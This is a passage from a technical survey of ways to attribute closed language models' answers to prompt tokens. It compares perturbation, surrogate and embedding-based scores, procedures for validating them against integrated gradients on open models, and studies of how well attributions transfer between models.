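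In Rauba and colleagues' clinical example, a model reads a patient description that points to heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect at the 5% level. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but a test with 40 samples can easily miss a real effect. Averaging the p-values for a word's synonyms can also hide a real effect. If one synonym changes the answers with a p-value of 0.001 and two others have p-values of 0.5, the average is 0.33. The test can also produce false positives. If each word had a single synonym, testing 100 words with no real effect would produce about five false positives at the 5% level.

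The choice of synonyms affects what the method can find. Replacing "accused" with "charged" may leave an answer unchanged because both words carry the same information, even if the answer depends entirely on that information. A low score therefore suggests that the exact word didn't matter, but its meaning still may have. The energy distance also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word made an answer more or less likely.

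On the clinical prompt, the rank correlation between the word scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. Across all pairs of seven models, correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. Rauba and colleagues see this as evidence that models differ in what they are sensitive to. They don't report how well two runs on the same model agree, so noise could account for much of the difference, although the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did stabilize as they took more samples.

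### Training a surrogate on past answers

Rezaee and colleagues train a separate model in advance so that they don't have to change each new prompt. They call the closed model 20,000 times and collect the prompts and answers. They then train a small network to give a low number, called an energy, to prompts and answers that belong together, and a high number to mismatched ones. They train a second network to pick the prompt sentences that keep the energy of a chosen answer sentence low. Once trained, this second network needs no further calls to the closed model.

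They tested the selected sentences by running the original model again, once with only those sentences and once with only the others. The faithfulness gap is the difference in how well the two new answers preserve the chosen answer sentence. In the main test, the model turned a list of facts into a short biography. The table shows the gap as measured by a model that checks whether the new answer implies the chosen sentence, and by the chosen sentence's log-probability.

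| Sentences chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B, implication | Gemma-2-9B, implication | Llama-3.1-8B, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| The model's own opinion | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 |

The surrogate clearly beat random choice but never beat text-only LIME. It outperformed Llama's explanation of itself, but Gemma's own selection had the highest implication gap for that model. Rezaee and colleagues nevertheless write that the surrogate outperforms the models' explanations of themselves. The difference between Llama and Gemma, together with the small gap for DeepSeek-V3 in MExGen's tests, suggests that the value of a model's own ranking varies a lot between models.

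Simple word matching between the facts and the biography did best by log-probability, by a wide margin. This isn't surprising, because the task is to restate listed facts, and it makes the task a poor test of whether a method can find less obvious influences.

Access to internals made less difference than one might expect. LIME with log-probabilities had an implication gap of 0.149 on Llama, against 0.131 from text alone. On Gemma, GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages gradients at random points, scored 0.160, below both the surrogate and text-only LIME. Rezaee and colleagues summed its token scores within each sentence and kept every sentence with a positive total, so that cutoff may partly explain the result.

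The surrogate's main supposed advantage is that it uses fewer model calls. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it starts saving calls after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME uses 1,000 calls per prompt. But their prompts average 15 sentences, and deleting one sentence at a time from a prompt of that length takes 16 calls. Compared with that method, the surrogate would start saving calls only after 1,250 prompts. It also needs new training data for each model and type of task.

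### Scores that never involve the model

Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, describe a method that they call model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any model. Its basic score doesn't use the model at all. The method looks up each word in GloVe, a fixed table with a vector of 50 numbers for each word, and adds the vectors to represent the prompt. It then subtracts one word's vector and computes three numbers:

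- The change in direction, $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the old and new sums.
- The relative change in the length of the sum.
- A total over the 50 dimensions that gives more weight to those where the word and the sum have opposite signs.

The word's importance is the product of the three factors. In the example "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" scores 0.89 × 0.76 × 15.67 = 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018.

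These scores would be the same for GPT-2, a current chat model or a model that ignores its prompt. They don't depend on the answer either, so the method can't explain why a model gave one answer instead of another. Since addition ignores order, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same scores. An optional extension takes a word's position into account, but it is trained on the basic score's rankings, so it adds no information about the model.

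The numbers in the example can't come from the formulas. Five of the seven words have a direction score above 0.5, which means that removing any one of them turns the vector sum by more than 90 degrees. But if the full sum has length 1, its dot products with the seven sums that each leave out one word must add up to 6. With the published direction and length scores, they add up to at most about 0.3.

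Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that fixed vectors miss the effect of context and that their method doesn't model how words interact. The scores might still help someone find unusual or content-rich words in a prompt, but they are not evidence of what any language model relied on.

### Calls and failures compared

Long prompts are expensive because both the number of calls and the length of each call grow with the prompt. Deleting one token at a time from a 10,000-token prompt means sending about 100 million tokens, which costs about $10 at GPT-6 Luna's input price. Sampling 100 random orders takes about a million calls averaging 5,000 tokens each, which costs about $500. Scoring sentences before words avoids most of this cost.

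The first four rows of the table assume one call per changed prompt. If the user samples 40 answers for each, the counts are 40 times as high.

| Method | Access needed | Calls for a 100-token prompt | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | Text; log-probabilities help | 101 | Redundant tokens score zero |
| Hierarchical perturbation | Text; log-probabilities help | About 15 to 400 or more | Discards chunks in which effects cancel |
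| Linear fit to random deletions (C-LIME) | Text; log-probabilities help | 500 to 1,000 | Rarely deletes redundant tokens together |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | Text; log-probabilities help | About 9,900 | Depends on responses to broken text |
| Distribution-based sensitivity analysis | Text and an embedding model | About 12,000 with three synonyms per token | Misses words whose synonyms carry the same information |
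| Trained surrogate | Text | None, after 20,000 for training | Scores only sentences and needs retraining for new models and tasks |
| VISTA's basic score | None | None | Doesn't depend on the model |

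## Using an open model as the reference for a closed one

Leap says the accuracy of PIZZA's scores still needs to be benchmarked, and expects this to be hard because there is no ground truth. With an open model, a user can do part of this test by scoring tokens with the text-only method, as if the model were closed, then computing integrated gradients with full access and checking whether the two sets of scores agree.

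Some researchers go further and use an open model's scores to explain a closed model's answers. This assumes that the two models rely on the same words, which is a much stronger assumption than the one made when testing a method on GPT-2, that the method works about as well on the closed model.

### The validation procedure

1. Choose an open model, a set of prompts and a target score. GPT-2 small is enough for plain next-word prediction, but prompts written for a chat model call for a current open model that follows instructions.
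2. Compute integrated gradients with at least two baselines. Check the completeness gap and double the number of steps.
3. Run the text-only method on the same model, using only what the closed service would return.
4. Convert both sets of scores to the same units, with the same treatment of signs.
5. Measure how well they agree, and how well some trivial scores agree with the same reference.
6. Test the reference itself with planted answers and ablation.

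For a choice between two tokens, the best target is the difference between their log-probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. Integrated gradients can attribute this difference to the input tokens, and an API user can compute it whenever both tokens are on the returned list of log-probabilities. If the closed service returns only text, a useful check is to run the text-only method twice on the open model, scoring answers by log-probabilities in the first run and by their text in the second. Any loss of agreement with integrated gradients in the second run then comes from scoring answers by their text.

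Captum can run ablation, LIME and Shapley sampling on the same open model as integrated gradients. Its default target for these methods is the log-probability, so switching only some of them to the probability would mean comparing attributions for different targets.

The two methods should also use the same baseline. Deleting a token shifts the positions of all later tokens, which integrated gradients never does, so the text-only method should instead replace the token with the stand-in from the integrated gradients baseline. If it estimates Shapley values with that stand-in, both sets of scores should add up to the same total, and their values can be compared as well as their order.

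To compare words, we can add up the integrated gradients scores of each word's tokens. The text-only method should remove whole words, because the effect of deleting a word isn't the sum of the effects of deleting its pieces. The same sum works for sentences, but it tends to favour long ones, so length is worth checking separately. Both methods also need to mask the same parts of the prompt. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* masks out the instructions wrapped around each input, so that the scores cover only the input.

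Two methods can disagree because they treat signs differently, even if neither is wrong. Suppose three words score 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1. The second word ranks last if we keep the signs and first if we ignore them. Keeping only positive scores, as Rezaee and colleagues did with sentences, would drop the second word. If the text-only method reports only the size of a change, as the energy distance does, we should compare it with the absolute value of each word's integrated gradients score. We should take the absolute value after summing within each word, so that opposite signs still cancel.

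### Measuring agreement

A rank correlation over a whole prompt can be low even when two methods agree on the tokens that matter. Suppose five tokens in a prompt of 100 have large effects and the other 95 have effects so small that noise determines their order. If both methods rank those five first and in the same order, their expected Spearman correlation is 0.14. Their top five tokens overlap completely, compared with an expected overlap of 5% by chance.

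Overlap also has weaknesses, since it depends on the choice of cutoff and ignores order above it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares scores for training documents, also uses rank-biased overlap. This measure compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the earlier comparisons more weight. The paper computes agreement for each test case and then averages, so a few cases with very large scores can't dominate the result.

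Three trivial scores make good controls:

- Random scores, or the text-only scores shuffled among the tokens, show how much agreement arises by chance.
- A token's position in the prompt may predict its score, because the earliest positions can attract large gradients.
- With a zero baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the embedding, so a token may score highly just because its embedding is long.

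If embedding length alone has a correlation of 0.5 with the reference, a correlation of 0.55 is very little evidence that a text-only method works. There is also an upper limit, since a sampled method can't be expected to agree with the reference better than it agrees with a second run of itself.

### Five tokens, two baselines

Suppose integrated gradients with two different baselines, and a text-only method, score a prompt of five tokens as follows:

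| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Text-only method | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

With baseline A, tokens 1 and 2 swap places relative to the text-only method, and so do tokens 3 and 4. Four tokens are each off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's correlation is

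$$1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

With baseline B, the order is the same as that of the text-only method.

| Comparison | Spearman | Kendall | Pearson | Same top token | Shared among top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only and A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.84 | No | 2 of 2 |
| Text-only and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.62 | No | 2 of 2 |

Kendall's correlation counts how many pairs of tokens the two methods put in the same order, and Pearson's uses the scores themselves. Someone who computed only baseline A would report a correlation of 0.8, while someone who computed only B would report perfect agreement. Neither figure means much without the last row, which compares A with B. The text-only method agrees with A at least as well as B does, and by Pearson's measure it agrees with both references better than they agree with each other.

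Any report of such a test should therefore give the agreement between the references next to the agreement with the method. Researchers should also fix the baselines in advance, since choosing one afterwards would let them pick the result. Five tokens are too few for a conclusion, because a random order has about a 7% chance (8 of the 120 possible orders) of reaching 0.8 or more against a given reference.

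### Studies that used gradients as the yardstick

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) compared attention weights with gradients and integrated gradients in LSTMs. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was 64.84% higher on average in a modified LSTM than in an ordinary one, and integrated gradients showed a similar trend. This is a relative increase, so the correlation could have risen from 0.2 to 0.33 or from 0.5 to 0.82.

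*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) used integrated gradients to judge people's explanations of what a model had relied on, on the grounds that the method is "axiomatically both interpretable and faithful". This reason is weak because the axioms don't guarantee that the scores match the effects of changing words. The paper allows for using another faithful method instead.

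Neither study used GPT-2. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) used a model closer to it in size, an OPT model with about 125 million parameters. The paper correlated a new importance measure with attention weights and gradient lengths, over about 189 million data points from two collections of text, to find out whether the new measure was redundant. A high correlation would have counted against the measure, so the gradients were not a standard of correctness.

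Other papers use ablation as the reference. For each example, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* fits a linear model to the effects of random ablations and treats the result as "an oracle of sorts" for its own faster method.

### Should any method be the standard?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh object that no attribution method can serve as a universal standard, because the methods often contradict each other and their reliability depends on the task and the model. Apollo Research, while defending integrated gradients, concedes that the field has not agreed on a best method.

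Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that judging one attribution method by another measures only how similar they are. They include ablation tests in this criticism, because measuring the effect of changing words is itself an attribution method. They used three methods to score the words in film reviews for a BERT classifier, and found that the best method depended on how the test changed the words. When the test deleted the highest-scoring words, the method that deletes one word at a time did best, with 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466. Replacing those words with plausible alternatives favored the method that averages over plausible alternatives, and replacing the unimportant words with padding favored the method that pads the rest of the sentence.

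Likewise, when integrated gradients is the reference, a text-only method could rank first simply because it resembles a path from the same baseline.

High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a method is right, but very low agreement can still reveal a serious mistake. Suppose a bug in the five-token example shifts every text-only score one place to the right, with the last score moving to the front. The correlation falls to −0.2 with both baseline A and baseline B. The two references rank the tokens differently, but a comparison with either one would reveal the bug. It would also reveal the problem with a score like VISTA's, which stays the same when the user explains " John" instead of " Mary".

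Moderate disagreement is harder to interpret because two exact methods can have a correlation of 0.33 when tokens are redundant. Planted answers and ablation help here. If the text-only method ranks a verified planted token first and integrated gradients doesn't, the reference or its settings are wrong. In the five-token example, the methods disagree about which of tokens 1 and 2 matters more, and which of tokens 3 and 4. Running the original prompt and then replacing each of these four tokens in turn would measure their effects directly. The results of Ju and colleagues are a reason to repeat the replacements with more than one kind of substitute.

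### Picking a closed model's important tokens with GPT-2

Hu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs*, used GPT-2 as a stand-in for ChatGPT when testing whether a text had been part of a closed model's training data. In one step, they replaced the most informative 10% of the text's tokens with synonyms and checked how the closed model's continuation changed. To find those tokens, they removed each token in turn, measured the change in what three sizes of GPT-2 would generate, and averaged the scores.

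The paper tests whether different open models, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, pick the same tokens. On all 50 texts, the overlap was higher than for random selection. This is a low bar, because two random selections of 10% of a text's tokens share only about 10% of their picks. The paper plots the overlap for each text but gives no average. The comparison also doesn't include ChatGPT, so it can't show that GPT-2 picks the tokens that matter for ChatGPT's output.

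The benefit for the detector was small. With ChatGPT as the target, its AUC (the chance that a training text scores higher than another text) was 0.919, compared with 0.914 when it changed random tokens. With the open Pythia-6.9B as the target, the figures were 0.937 and 0.931. The detector also uses several other signals, so even a perfect choice of tokens might not have added much.

Hu and colleagues suggest that models agree partly because language itself makes some words, such as proper nouns, more informative. If so, a simple rule that picks names and rare words might do nearly as well as GPT-2.

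### Agreement between models

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested transfer more directly. They gave yes-or-no questions about a passage to 11 models, three of them closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). They then deleted one sentence or word of the passage at a time and recorded how much the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities changed. For each pair of models, they computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's explains.

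| What is compared | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Preference between the two answers | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Average attention (open models only) | 0.904 |

Models that give similar answers can thus depend on different parts of the text, especially at the word level. Noise explains little of the gap for sentences, because repeated measurements gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913, whereas shuffling the scores gave 0.175. Both values come from sentences, and the effects of single words may be noisier, which could explain part of their lower figure.

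Agreement between models' internals can be misleading. Attention was nearly the same across open models, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how deleting sentences affected another. Agreement between two models' integrated gradients scores would also need to be checked against the effects of changing the text.

Results varied widely between prompts around the median. For GPT-4o, the best open stand-in was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for word matching and 29% for chance. In the other two thirds, it was right only 47% of the time. The open model's confidence in its answer didn't help predict where its scores would transfer.

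Rauba and colleagues compared GPT-4's word scores with those of five open models on a single clinical prompt and found rank correlations near zero (−0.07 to 0.04). Noise may explain much of the disagreement.

### Screening, and holding the answer fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They estimate that explaining 50 prompts with LIME takes 50,000 calls and costs over $100 on GPT-4o. Their framework computes the explanation on a cheap model instead, if two checks pass. First, a statistical test on up to 50 examples must show that the cheap model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's. Then, for each new prompt, the two models must give the same answer.

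The explanations achieved over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost. Fidelity here measures how well a linear explanation predicts the expensive model's answers to altered prompts, not the share of token scores that match. The first check selects for this result because it rejects cheap models that fall short of 90%. The second check is consistent with Chlenski and colleagues' finding that the $r^2$ for deleting sentences rose to between 0.51 and 0.56 when both models answered correctly.

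Another approach doesn't require the two models to give the same answer. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, take the closed model's answer as given and use a smaller open model to measure how its probability changes when parts of the prompt are removed. *AttriBoT* (2024) also uses a small model to compute scores for a large model's answer, and reports that the two models' deletion scores are highly correlated. According to the paper, this should hold mainly for models that share an architecture, training data and training objective. Few closed models have an open counterpart that similar. The open model may also be very unlikely to give the closed model's answer. If GPT-2 assigns an answer a probability of one in a billion, its scores measure small changes in the probability of a text it would almost never generate.

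Picov and Goru tested part of their method on questions in which people had labelled the words they considered important, but a model can rely on different words. For example, Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer questions about a text, and it still gave the same answer 64% of the time after they removed the questions.

Scores for whole examples in a prompt may transfer between models more easily than scores for single tokens. *DETAIL* (2024) scored 20 examples with the open Vicuna-7b, dropped 10, and gave the rest to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy on four datasets was 84%, 81%, 69% and 52%, compared with 66%, 62%, 42% and 45% when examples were dropped at random. In the same experiment on open models, five of the 20 examples had wrong labels. Mislabeled examples are likely to hurt any model, so the gain doesn't require the two models to rely on the same words. In another test, reordering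 the examples by score helped GPT-3.5 only when some labels were wrong.

*DETAIL* used a method other than integrated gradients to compute its scores. On the open models, integrated gradients summed over each example did about as well as random choice. None of these transfer studies applied integrated gradients scores from an open model to a closed one, so evidence for that step is still missing.

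### What GPT-2 leaves out

GPT-2 is a particularly poor stand-in for a model deployed in 2026. The smallest model that Chlenski and colleagues tested, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed poorly with all the others, including larger Qwen models, and GPT-2 small is about a quarter of that size.

Instruction training changes what the scores can measure. Chlenski and colleagues found that log-probabilities separated questions whose answer is true from those whose answer is false only in models trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 was not trained this way, so there may be little to attribute in its preference between two answers. It also never learned to treat a system prompt or a request such as "Answer in 1 word" as an instruction.

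If a closed model generates hidden reasoning before it answers, GPT-2 has no equivalent step. A current open reasoning model is a closer match, but its reasoning may differ from the closed model's even when both reach the same answer.

GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a 10,000-token prompt doesn't fit. Splitting the prompt into pieces would break any dependence between distant parts, and users often want an attribution for a long document because of those dependencies.

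Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well an open model's explanations transfer instead of assuming it. A user can do this while using the open model's scores to choose which words to test. For a 100-word prompt, the open model ranks the words, and the user replaces the top five and five random others, one at a time, in the closed model's prompt. Including the original prompt, this takes 11 calls, compared with 101 to test every word. Repeated sampling, if needed, multiplies both counts by the same factor. If the random words change the answer as much as the top five do, the ranking has not transferred for that prompt.
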